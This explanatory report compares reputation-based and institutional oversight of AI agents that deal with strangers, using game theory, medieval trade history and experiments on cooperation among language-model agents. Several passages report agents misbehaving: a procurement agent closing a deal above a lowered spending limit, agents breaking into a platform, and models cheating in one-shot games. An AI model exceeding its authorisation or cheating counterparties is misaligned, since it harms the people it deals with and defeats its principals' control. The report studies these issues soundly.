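# Reputation or Institutions: How to Oversee AI Agents That Deal With Strangers

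## The problem of overseeing an agent that strangers must deal with

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as buying goods, writing to people or calling other software. Many agents work inside a single organisation, which can inspect and correct them. Others deal with outsiders when they place orders, negotiate prices or ask for access to accounts. The person, firm or agent on the other side may have no earlier dealings to go by. This report is about what can keep an agent honest in that situation.

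Suppose a small firm that repairs coffee machines uses an agent to buy spare parts. Another agent, using the name of a parts wholesaler, offers it forty pumps for 1,000 dollars, payable in advance. The firm's usual supplier charges 1,300 dollars. Neither the agents nor the businesses have dealt with each other before. The purchasing agent must decide whether to pay.

The buyer cannot tell who sent the seller's agent. The wholesaler may exist but know nothing of the offer. The buyer also cannot tell what terms the agent is authorized to accept, and the wholesaler may refuse to ship if the price is lower than it allows. The buyer cannot see how the agent has behaved in the past, and it is unclear who would refund the money if the pumps never arrive.

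An honest seller saves the firm 300 dollars. A dishonest one costs it 1,000, and the firm still has to buy pumps from the old supplier. Paying makes sense on average only if the chance that the seller is honest is above 1,000/1,300, or about 77%. A good track record might raise the buyer's confidence above that threshold. A refund scheme would lower the threshold instead. If the firm could expect to recover 800 dollars after a fraud, it would be risking 200 to gain 300, and a 40% chance of honesty would be enough. Refusing every stranger avoids the risk, but the firm never gets the cheaper pumps and an honest new wholesaler finds no customers.

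### The parties behind the two agents

The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The purchasing agent acts for the repair firm, and the seller's agent acts for the wholesaler if the offer is genuine. The *operator* is whoever runs the agent and can change or stop it. A firm that runs its own agent is both principal and operator, but if it rents one, the service provider is the operator. The *developer* is the company or group that made the underlying AI model. One developer's model could power both agents in the pump deal without the developer taking part in the sale. The *counterparty* is whoever is on the other side of the deal, so each business here is the other's counterparty.

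Knowing who developed an agent tells the buyer little about how it will behave. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent from an *instance* of it, which is the model as set up for one particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. Two instances of the same model can therefore behave differently. A price list would be an equally poor guide, because an agent adapts as it goes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as software that plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. If the repair firm hesitates, the seller's agent may try a discount, a deadline or a different story.

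### How much agent traffic there is

Dealings between strangers are hard to count. The closest figures come from companies that manage or screen web traffic, and each company sees only its own customers' traffic.

The amount of non-human internet traffic is a poor measure of the spread of AI agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) use it this way at the start of an article on infrastructure for agents, citing a figure from Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, that over half of internet traffic is now non-human. But in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report for Cloudflare that the figure covers automated traffic of every kind. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026, 52% of requests were to copy pages for training AI models, which doesn't involve buying anything.

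HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) gives a narrower count, separating agents from crawlers on the sites of the company's customers. Agents, including browsers with an AI agent built in, made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic on those sites in December 2025, after growing 7,851% in a year from a very low base. According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, the company counted about eight times as many agent requests in October 2026 as in August. Product and search pages received 85% of the October requests, and checkout and payment pages received 1.9%. The checkout share was down from 2.4% in September, but total requests rose about 2.6-fold, so requests to checkout pages roughly doubled, though such requests may not end in orders.

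DataDome, another bot-screening firm, recorded a similar jump a little earlier, from 12.5 million requests by agent-driven browsers in August to 58.2 million in September (Help Net Security, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, 2026). Such counts are probably too low, because browsers that imitate human behaviour routinely get past the filters (Osmonbekov, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, 2026). They also don't distinguish a regular customer's agent from a stranger's. Still, they support the conclusion that agents visit a great many outside businesses, mostly to browse, and that a small but fast-growing number reach the checkout.

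### Identity, authentication, authorisation and reputation

People often run these four words together, and the pump offer shows why that is a mistake.

*Identity* means which agent this is and whom it belongs to. A name or number distinguishes one wholesaler's sales agent from all the others. *Authentication* is the check that the agent or its sender is who it claims to be. The repair firm needs this check because anybody can type the wholesaler's name into a message. Impostors already do something similar on the web. Analysts at HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of the requests labelled as ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity bots came from somewhere else.

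*Authorisation* is the permission a principal has given an agent, with its scope and time limit. If the offer carries a valid digital signature from the wholesaler, the buyer knows where it came from, but not whether the wholesaler lets its agent sell pumps at 25 dollars apiece. Reid and colleagues give an example from the buying side. A company allows its procurement agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiations, the company notices that it meant 10,000 and lowers the limit in its access system. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new figure. The purchase lacks the company's permission, even though both firms and both agents are genuine and nobody has lied.

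*Reputation* is what others know or report about past conduct. Online, it is usually a *reputation score*, a summary of past ratings attached to an identifier and shown to future counterparties. An offer from an account with an excellent score can still be fraudulent, for instance if a thief took over the account last night. A wholesaler that opened last month can pass every check on its identity and its agent's authority but have no reputation.

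The design that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu report from a workshop in August 2026 separates an agent's identifier from its profile. The identifier ties the agent to a responsible legal person without showing who that person is. The profile can record the principal, the scope of the agent's authority and who approved it. A counterparty decides how much of this to ask for, so a buyer might ask for none of it when making a ten-dollar purchase but insist on the full profile for a large transfer.

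### Two ways of keeping an agent honest

*Relationship-based oversight* keeps conduct in check through repeated dealing, reputation and personal accountability. The repair firm would probably pay its usual supplier in advance without much thought, because the supplier wants next month's order and other repairers in town would soon hear about a fraud.

*Institutional oversight* relies on written rules, records and third parties that can impose sanctions, regardless of who is involved. Here the firm could buy from a wholesaler it knows nothing about, because a marketplace holds the payment until the pumps arrive or a court can order the wholesaler to return it. Merchants used both methods long before software did the buying.

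These are ideal types, kept pure so that real cases can be compared with them. Most real arrangements mix the two. For example, an online marketplace may display seller ratings and also refund cheated buyers under published rules.

Reid and colleagues draw a related distinction based on what trust can rest on. Where one organisation governs every agent, trust rests on provenance, meaning that the organisation knows where each agent came from. Where several organisations operate under an agreed framework, the framework mediates between them. In open environments, with no common authority, trust is "verified or absent". The pump offer is an example. The agreed framework is close to institutional oversight as defined here. Their scheme has no separate tier for relationship-based oversight, and they are wary of judging a stranger by its behaviour, since the evidence takes several dealings to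 build up and a hostile counterparty can manipulate it. But they do not think institutions are ready for open environments either. In their account, the technical standards for agents' credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body exists to issue the credentials.

### What either kind of oversight must supply

If the pumps never come, the repair firm needs oversight that provides four things: attribution of the act, evidence of what happened, a sanction that matters to someone, and a remedy for the injured party. The two ideal types provide these in different ways.

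| | Relationship-based oversight | Institutional oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The buyer recognises a seller it has dealt with | A register or checked credential links the agent to its principal |
| Evidence | The buyer's own experience and the reports of others | Records and agreed terms that a third party can inspect |
| Sanction | Lost orders and lost standing | A fine, a forfeited deposit or exclusion from a market |
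| Remedy | The seller makes good in order to keep the customer | A refund, damages or a reversed payment |

Attribution means assigning responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. It gets harder as more agents are involved. The seller's agent may have passed the order to another company's shipping agent, and somebody then has to work out where the order went wrong. Chan and colleagues propose *identity binding*, which involves authenticating a legal identity, such as a person or a corporation, and then linking it to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public. Car number plates work similarly, since a passer-by can note the plate while a registry holds the owner's name. Attribution succeeded in the year's best-known incident, when agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face turned out to be OpenAI's, but Hadfield and colleagues expect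 that a malicious operator who hides its involvement would be harder to find.

Evidence matters even when everyone knows who the seller is. The wholesaler may insist that "delivery" meant handing the parcel to a carrier, while the buyer's agent took it to mean arrival at the workshop. Reid and colleagues list such differences of interpretation among the causes of deals that a principal never approved, and suggest that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before either commits. Without one, each business has only its own log and little reason to accept the other's.

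A sanction must fall on someone who would mind it, and an agent does not fear dismissal. Its identity may also last no longer than the task, so the sanction must reach the principal, the operator or perhaps the developer. It must also be large enough to remove the gain from cheating. Suppose supplying the pumps would cost the seller 800 dollars. An honest sale then earns 200 dollars and a fraud earns 1,000, so cheating brings in 800 more. If every fraud is sanctioned, any sanction above 800 dollars removes the gain. If only one fraud in four is sanctioned, the sanction must exceed 3,200 dollars. If nobody can trace the seller or prove what happened, no sanction is large enough, so attribution and evidence have to come first.

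Punishing the seller and compensating the repair firm are separate tasks. If the marketplace only expels the seller, the firm is still 1,000 dollars short, and if the marketplace refunds the firm from its own funds, the seller may keep the money. Timing also matters, because two proposed safeguards help little once the seller has withdrawn the cash. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before a transaction clears, so that a principal can still step in. Chan and colleagues list "rollbacks", ways of voiding or undoing an agent's actions, among the infrastructure that agents need.

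### A named human who answers for the agent

One proposal between the two ideal types is to link a person to every agent. Chan and colleagues describe a company staffed by agents in which each agent has at least one human who can answer for its actions, with that information available to outsiders or to a third-party mediator. Reid and colleagues similarly ask for an identifiable party answerable for the agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it.

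Suppose the pump offer names the wholesaler's sales manager as the responsible person. If the repair firm knows her, or knows people who do, her name provides relationship-based assurance because she wants to keep her standing in the trade. If nobody at the firm has heard of her, a fraudster could have invented her as easily as the wholesaler, so her name is only as reliable as the institution behind it. Someone must have checked that she exists and accepted the role, and someone must be able to make her compensate the firm or explain what happened.

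Knowing her name does not establish how much of the responsibility is hers, either. Chan and colleagues note that the employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the corporation that employs them could each bear some of it. A person can also be responsible for an agent without controlling what it does. When both sides of a sale are automated, the deal can close before any person has read it, and the sales manager may first learn of the forty pumps from the complaint. Her control over the offer depends on the limits and approval points she set beforehand.

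## How repeated dealing and enforced rules each keep traders honest

The repair firm trusts its usual supplier because the supplier wants next month's order. Economists can calculate how much that order has to matter to keep the supplier honest. Their standard tool is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two traders each decide whether to deal honestly or cheat, without knowing what the other will do. If both are honest, each earns R, the reward. If both cheat, each earns P, the punishment. If only one cheats, that trader earns T, the temptation, and the victim earns S. T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and then S.

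In a single deal, each trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. Both therefore cheat and get P, though both would have preferred R.

### The value of the next deal

Now suppose the two expect to go on trading. Each deals honestly until the other cheats, and after that never deals honestly with them again. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a trader gives to the next deal compared with the present one. An honest trader earns R now, δR in the next deal, δ²R in the one after and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A trader who cheats today earns T once and P in every later deal, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Honesty is at least as good when

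R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A trader who gives the next deal at least half the weight of this one has no reason to cheat.

The weight δ is low if a trader is impatient or if the two may never meet again. Take a trader who values a guaranteed deal next month at 95% of a deal today. If the chance of another deal with the same partner is 90%, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Honesty is then worth 20.7 and cheating 10.9. If the chance is only 30%, δ drops to about 0.29, and honesty is worth 4.2 against 5.4 for cheating. The prospect of future deals is then too weak to keep the trader honest, even though the trader is as patient as before and each deal pays the same.

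The pump sale has a similar threshold, although only the seller can cheat. If the seller earns 200 dollars from an honest sale, 1,000 from a fraud and nothing more from a customer it has cheated, the threshold is (1,000 − 200)/(1,000 − 0), or 0.8. A wholesaler with a regular monthly order easily exceeds this, but one that sees only a one-in-ten chance of a second order does not.

Clearing the threshold doesn't guarantee honesty, because a trader who expects the other to cheat forever does best by cheating forever too. The argument also fails if both traders know which deal will be the last. Neither has a reason to be honest in that deal, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. Permanent retaliation is also a harsh response to an accident, such as a parcel lost in the post. Under tit-for-tat, a milder rule that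 the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, a trader starts honestly and then copies the partner's last move.

### When partners keep changing

The repair firm can't threaten to withhold its next order from a seller it will never meet again, but it could still be safe if other buyers punished the seller on its behalf. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) examines when self-interested traders who keep changing partners would do so. It shows that a community can sometimes stay honest even when each member knows only their own experience. The threat of contagion deters cheating. A trader who meets a cheat starts cheating too, as does each new victim, until honest trade collapses for everybody, including the trader who started it.

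Contagion is slow, though. The number of cheats can at most double in each round of trading, so it takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone in a market of 1,000 traders, and at least twenty in a market of a million. Meanwhile, the first cheat can find plenty of honest victims. Kandori recognised that the arrangement is also brittle, since a small disturbance can set off the collapse. In a 1994 paper on traders who cannot recognise one another, however, Glenn Ellison showed that honesty can survive a little noise, without extraordinary patience, if everyone can use a public signal to know when to stop retaliating.

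A community can target punishment better if traders know something about each other's past. Kandori's other main result is that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members if each trader carries a label that changes by a fixed rule according to what the trader does.

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) give one such rule in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. A trader who followed the rule in their own previous deal cheats any partner who broke it in theirs. In all other cases, the trader deals honestly. The next trader to meet a cheat therefore delivers the punishment, even though someone else was the victim.

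With the payoffs above and S = 0, a trader who cheats gets 5 today and 0 in the next deal, while an honest trader gets 3 in both. Honesty is at least as profitable if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least two-thirds. This threshold is higher than 0.5 because the punishment lasts for one deal instead of forever. But δ now depends on the chance of trading again with anybody in the community, which may be close to 1 even if the chance of meeting the same partner again is tiny.

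A trader who was never harmed by a cheat might see no reason to punish them. In this simple game, cheating a cheat is profitable, which gives the trader a reason. But a merchant who has to turn down a good sale to join a boycott needs some other reason to take part. Milgrom and colleagues answer that the community must then boycott those who fail to join.

All this assumes that a trader's next partner knows how the last deal went. Milgrom and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which two endless lines of traders pass each other in opposite directions. No two traders meet twice, and no trader's conduct can affect how later partners behave, so everyone cheats at every opportunity, however patient they are.

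Real markets fall somewhere between full information and none. Biologists have studied a similar case called *indirect reciprocity*, in which people help someone because others will later help them in return. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave a threshold for it in a 2005 review, and *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) interprets that threshold as the minimum level of observability needed for reputation to work.

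Suppose that helping costs c and is worth b to the person who receives it. The members of a community help everyone except those they know to be selfish. A helper pays c and receives b, which leaves b − c. A selfish member pays nothing and still gets help from anyone who doesn't know their record. If q is the probability that the other side knows it, the selfish member earns b(1 − q) on average. Helping pays better when b − c > b(1 − q), or

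q > c/b.

If help costs 2 to give and is worth 10 to receive, the threshold is 0.2, meaning that helpers earn more than selfish members only when the other side knows a member's record more than one time in five. If it knows the record one time in ten, a selfish member earns 9 and a helper 8. If it knows half the time, the selfish member earns 5 and the helper still earns 8. One in five is not very demanding, but the threshold rises as the benefit gets closer to the cost. When help worth 10 costs 8 to give, the other side must know the record more than four times in five.

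The record must also distinguish cheating from refusing to help a cheat. If both count against a member, honest members damage their own standing whenever they enforce the norm. The rule in Milgrom and colleagues' model avoids this by treating justified retaliation as proper conduct.

### The Maghribi traders and the argument over them

The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, would send goods to a human agent overseas, who sold them where the merchant couldn't watch. The agent could disappear with the goods, understate the price or neglect the job. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, argues that agents stayed honest mainly because they feared for their reputation in the whole group.

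In his explanation, merchants who expect each other to avoid known cheats each have a selfish reason to do the same, even if they aren't indignant about a fraud against someone else. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little future income to lose, and so has more reason to cheat the next employer. An agent in good standing costs less to keep honest.

The evidence comes from letters that survived in a synagogue in Fustat. When word spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem had embezzled another trader's money, merchants dropped him, and he later wrote that nobody in those lands would go into partnership with him. After a merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, Yaḥyā complained that his debtors were conspiring to withhold payment. These debtors had no part in the original quarrel, and the theory of community enforcement requires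 such outsiders to join in the punishment.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, call Greif's account untenable. They find that none of his cases proves that a coalition existed, and they argue that the traders used the legal system to enforce agency agreements. They accept only that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which contributed to informal enforcement. Part of the dispute is about the meaning of single words. Edwards and Ogilvie took Abūn's letter to mean that someone had accused him in a court of law, but Greif replies that the original has *majlis*, a word for any place where people gather.

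Greif also finds at most four lawsuits between Maghribi merchants and their agents in all the works his critics cite. Of the 745 documents in the main collection, at most six are court papers that might reflect a trade dispute. The sample his critics draw on contains at least 550 Maghribi partners and agents but at most ten Muslims, although people of different faiths cooperated freely in other matters. In Genoa, where Greif thinks courts and one-to-one relationships mattered more, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18% of the total that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164.

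The shortage of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it looks, since, as Greif points out, a court may hear few cases either because everybody fears it or because nobody uses it. The gossip in the letters is more persuasive. About 15% of their content is about how other traders behaved. Greif contrasts this with a sixteenth-century Genoese archive of thousands of letters, none of which shares the details of a deal with outsiders.

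The two sides also agree on more than their tone suggests. Greif agrees that the Maghribis used courts for debts and estates, and that courts helped define misconduct and make it public. His opponents accept that reputation played some part in enforcement, but they disagree with him about how large that part was.

Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, reexamined over 200 of the letters and offers a different account of how reputation could have spread. She describes tight local clusters of traders with a few links between them. News can travel far in a few steps through such a network, so the traders need not all know one another. She concludes that this structure can support trade among large numbers of people who live far apart.

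### A judge who cannot force anyone to pay

Letters are less help when a merchant's correspondents have never heard of the other party. At the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries, merchants often brought samples and promised to deliver the rest later. If the goods turned out to be poor, the seller might already be far away. Milgrom and colleagues built a model of how a private judge, the "law merchant", could have kept such traders honest with no power to seize property. A deal goes through six steps:

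1. Before trading, each merchant may pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. The two trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A merchant may complain to the judge, at some cost, but only after having made the inquiry in step 1.
4. If one merchant was honest and the other cheated, the judge awards damages to the victim.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge records any judgment that remains unpaid and tells whoever asks about it next.

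Merchants refuse to trade with anyone who has an unpaid judgment against them, so a cheat pays the damages if future trade is worth more than the amount owed.

The conditions can be tight. In one example, an honest deal earns 1 unit of profit, cheating earns 7, an inquiry costs a third of a unit, and a complaint costs 3. Half of any payment is lost in the transfer, perhaps because the cheat's wealth is in land and hard to turn into cash. The judgment must cost the cheat at least 6 units to cancel the gain from cheating. Of those 6 units, the victim receives 3, just enough to cover the cost of complaining.

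The cheat will pay 6 units only if future trade is worth that much. Each later deal earns two-thirds of a unit after the inquiry fee, so with δ = 0.9 future trade is worth 0.67 × 0.9/0.1, or about 6 units, which is barely enough. If trade is less frequent and δ is 0.8, future trade is worth only 2.7 units, and the cheat keeps the 7 units and leaves. A larger fine wouldn't help, because the judge cannot collect it. Milgrom and colleagues note that judges at the fairs had to keep awards below the value of attending future fairs.

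The condition in step 3 gives each merchant a reason to pay for checking a stranger's record. Because these checks deter cheats and so protect everyone else, each merchant would rather let others pay for them. The judge therefore hears complaints only from merchants who made the inquiry. He also earns his fee when no dispute occurs.

The judge may also be dishonest and threaten to report a false judgment unless an honest merchant bribes him. Milgrom and colleagues show that this threat can fail if merchants expect one bribe to lead to endless further demands, because they then stay away and the judge loses his fee. They find that it is harder to stop a merchant from paying the judge to conceal a real unpaid judgment, since both profit.

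The judge in this model is an institution, with rules, records and hearings. But his only sanction is the loss of future trade, so he depends on the same mechanism as the Maghribi letter-writers. He makes information easy to get, since a merchant can ask him one question instead of tracking down a stranger's previous partners. Milgrom and colleagues conclude that reputation and institutions complement each other. In their view, state courts later made the arrangement easier to run, because when a court can seize property, not every merchant has to check every partner.

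Historians dispute the factual background. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. Ogilvie, in *Medieval Champagne Fairs*, adds that trade flourished when rulers offered this enforcement to everyone and declined when they reserved it for privileged groups. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, considers the story of a separate medieval merchant law a myth.

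If these critics are right, the fairs don't prove that long-distance trade can do without public authority. But the model's logic doesn't depend on the history. Anyone who designs a private system of judgments today still has to make the fine large enough to deter cheating and make it worthwhile for victims to complain, but small enough that a cheat will pay it.

### A whole town as guarantor

Greif has described a different medieval solution, the *community responsibility system*, most fully in his 2006 book *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*. Suppose a merchant from Florence leaves London without paying for a load of wool. The London court can't reach him, so it seizes the goods of other Florentines in town. They protest to the authorities in Florence, where a court can reach him and makes him pay so that other Florentines can go on trading in London.

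The wool seller only needs to know that the buyer belongs to Florence and that Florence wants to keep its access to London. The buyer may never come back, which would put his own δ close to zero, but the town expects to trade for decades. In effect, the system replaces the individual's stake in the future with the town's, and adds a local court that can pass the cost on to the person responsible.

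Innocent merchants bear the cost until that happens. The system also depends on checking who belongs to which town. Greif argues that it declined in the late thirteenth century partly because of its own success. As trade and towns grew, it became easier to pass as a citizen of another town, and wealthy merchants resented having their goods at risk for the debts of neighbours they barely knew. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this account too for the Champagne fairs, where they find no role for merchant communities in enforcing contracts.

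### What each additional partner costs

Relationships and rules also differ in cost. *Relation-based versus Rule-based Governance* (Li, 2003) compares how the cost of each grows with the number of partners. Relationships need almost no preparation. A trader begins with brothers, then moves on to cousins, classmates, people from the same town, and finally strangers. Each new circle takes more effort to test and monitor. Because knowledge of partners is personal, the head of a firm can hardly delegate this work.

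Enforced rules are expensive to set up. Before the first deal, somebody has to draft laws, train judges and build up the accountants, auditors and rating agencies that let people check facts. After that, each additional contract between strangers costs very little. Li also warns that a written rule can be useless without institutions to enforce it. Most countries adopted the same rule about red lights decades ago, but drivers in some of them ignore it.

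Suppose, as a made-up example, that the first partner costs 1 unit to vet, the second 2, and the nth n. Relationships with n partners then cost n(n + 1)/2 units in total. If rules cost 5,000 units to set up and 1 more for each partner, relationships cost less for up to 100 partners, and rules cost less beyond that.

| Partners | Cost of relationships | Cost of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 5,010 |
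| 100 | 5,050 | 5,100 |
| 101 | 5,151 | 5,101 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 6,000 |

Rules become cheaper at 101 partners, but that figure depends heavily on who pays to set them up. If 1,000 firms share the 5,000 units equally, each pays 5, and rules are cheaper even for a firm with only four partners. But every firm would like the others to pay, so a market may stay with relationships long after shared rules would have been cheaper for everyone. Li makes a similar point about taxpayers, who bear the full cost of each dollar they put into building a legal system but receive only a small part of the benefit.

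The shift from relationships to enforced rules may also be difficult. As a market opens up, newcomers make it easier to drop an old partner, which weakens existing relationships. Courts that can replace them may take much longer to develop. Li argues that neither method works well in the meantime, and he partly blames this for the Asian financial crisis of 1997. The economist Avinash Dixit developed the cost comparison in *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004). In a related model, he found that medium-sized communities can fare worst, because they are too large for self-enforcing honesty and too small to justify the cost of formal enforcement.

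### Private commercial orders beside the courts

Relationships persist in large markets with good courts, although a simple reading of the cost argument predicts that they will disappear. Lisa Bernstein's 1992 study describes diamond dealers in New York who rely on handshakes and settle disputes through their own club's arbitrators, even though the city has many commercial lawyers. A dealer who ignores an award risks losing membership, and diamond exchanges in other countries may post the dealer's photograph with a notice of the default.

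Bernstein (2016) found something similar in manufacturing. *Beyond Relational Contracts* describes procurement in a market of closely connected firms, where the network helps govern contracts. *Contracts Without Courts or Clans* extends the idea to reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers, and describes how reinsurers investigate counterparties, invest in particular relationships and create channels that spread information widely.

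An association of Toyota's parts suppliers in Japan had about 156 members in 1973, and only three had left by 1984, according to figures Li cites. Japanese supply contracts often ran to just three or four pages, in which the parties promised little beyond good faith. Such brief contracts seem odd for one of the world's most sophisticated industries if one considers only the number of partners.

Li's own theory explains this better. Two firms can hold each other to anything they both observe, such as whether an engineer made a real effort to fix a fault, but a court can enforce only what one of them can prove to an outsider. A relationship can therefore enforce terms that a contract can't when quality, speed or discretion is hard to prove. This advantage doesn't vanish when the market grows.

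The diamond trade also mixes the two kinds of oversight. The club has a membership list, written rules and arbitrators whose awards New York courts will enforce, but a dealer's main worry is that colleagues will stop trading with him. As in the law merchant model, an arbitrator decides who is at fault and the other traders do much of the punishing.

### What the theory takes for granted about the traders

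The formulas above work only for traders with certain properties. Hu and colleagues list eight preconditions for reputation, of which the three most important here are a lasting identity, memory and sensitivity to future loss. We can use the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) to see what happens when each one is missing.

P is what a cheat earns in later deals, once others have stopped dealing honestly. If the cheat can take a new name for free and trade as a newcomer in good standing, it earns R in later deals instead. With the usual numbers, the threshold becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 3), or 1, so no trader who discounts the future at all will be deterred.

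Memory has a more gradual effect. Suppose half of the cheat's later partners know about the fraud and half do not. Even if the cheat behaves well from then on, each later deal brings in 1 or 3 with equal probability, or 2 on average. This raises the threshold from 0.5 to 2/3. The victims' memory of the fraud makes no difference unless the next partner hears about it.

The prospect of future loss deters cheating only if the person making the decision cares about it. A salesman on commission who plans to resign on Friday may cheat a customer on Thursday, even if his firm would lose years of orders, because his δ is close to zero although the firm's is high. Firms therefore hold back bonuses, check large sales or dismiss people, so that some of the future loss falls on the person who could cause it.

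Hu and colleagues go further and trace all eight preconditions to having a body that persists, suffers and is hard to copy. They therefore argue that agents built on language models cannot support a reputation at all. But the mathematics requires only a party that lasts from one deal to the next, that others can recognise, and that bears the loss when its reputation suffers. A wholesaler has no body, yet it can have good reason to protect its reputation, because its owners lose money when customers leave.

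A private judge, like merchants who gossip about cheats, has power only over traders who expect to return under the same identity. Anyone else can leave a judgment unpaid without consequence. A court that can seize property doesn't depend on the seller wanting future trade. It can take 1,000 dollars from a wholesaler that has already decided to close, as long as it knows whose money to take and the money is within its reach.

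## Experiments with reputation and enforced rules among language-model agents

The formulas for honest trade assume that a trader compares the immediate gain from cheating with the later loss. An agent built on a language model might not do this, since it owns nothing and may never run again after the deal. To test this, researchers give agents points in a simulated game, instruct them to collect as many as they can, and then change the rules. If the agents respond to incentives, they should cheat less once cheating loses them points later.

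### Whether the next deal matters

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The agents played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish play leaves everybody worse off. Each combination of models, game and rules ran three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

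The agents cheated less when they dealt with the same players repeatedly. When players met only once, the newer models almost always cheated. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. On a scale where 0 is what players earn if everybody cheats and 1 is what they earn if everybody cooperates, average earnings were 0.07. They rose to 0.59 when the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round each time.

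It is less clear that language-model agents weigh the future as the theory assumes. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma between 70% and 90%, and agents that kept the same partner behaved much the same throughout. This proves little, because with the payoffs in this version (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1) the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5, so cooperation could be in an agent's interest at every value they tried. A 30% chance would have been a harder test. The result for agents that changed partners is more troubling, because they tended to cooperate more when future rounds were less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

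### Judging strangers by their record

An older experiment suggested that reputation works with some models and not others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave twelve agents 10 units each. In each of twelve rounds, half of the agents chose how much to give to a stranger, who received double the amount. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. No two agents met twice, so donors could benefit from giving only through their reputation. After the last round, the richer half stayed on, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. The cycle ran for ten generations.

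Since a gift doubles in value, the condition q > c/b requires donors to know a recipient's record more than half the time. The game gave them this information in every round, yet cooperation still depended on the model. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned considerably more than those using Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those using GPT-4o. GPT-4o's agents grew more distrustful from one generation to the next. Runs with the same model also turned out differently, depending on which strategies the first agents happened to write. All three models are now out of date, but the variation between runs is a reason to be wary of any experiment with only one run.

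In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave agents more ways to use a record through a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner and adds a score from −1 to 1. If the agent judges the encounter good or bad, it can pass the assessment on as gossip. It then decides whether to stay connected to that partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game, RepuNet sustained cooperation, which collapsed without it. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut ties with exploitative ones.

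It is hard to say how much of this was due to reputation, because cooperation fell whenever Ren and colleagues removed any one component. They also found that the agents, unlike people, preferred to pass on good news, which is a problem for a market where buyers depend on warnings.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies gossip among self-interested agents. According to a summary in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), it found that gossip can sustain cooperation if each agent reads the others' messages before acting. But *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that language models tend to be too forgiving and can be unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run.

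*CoopEval* gives the least favourable result for reputation. When players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record, the average was 0.32, little more than half the figure for a fixed partner. Agents punished partners who had cheated in the last round by cheating them 80% to 100% of the time. But they failed to reward good conduct, and cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

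Tewolde and colleagues also tried a fuller record that showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, so that agents could tell justified punishment from cheating. The average fell to 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so the drop may not be real. The researchers suspect that the models handle long histories badly.

Part of the gap between the RepuNet and *CoopEval* results may arise because a RepuNet agent can drop a partner who cheats, as the repair firm can ignore the cheap pumps. A *CoopEval* player has to play whoever comes next, so it can punish a cheat only by cheating in return.

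### Paying to punish others

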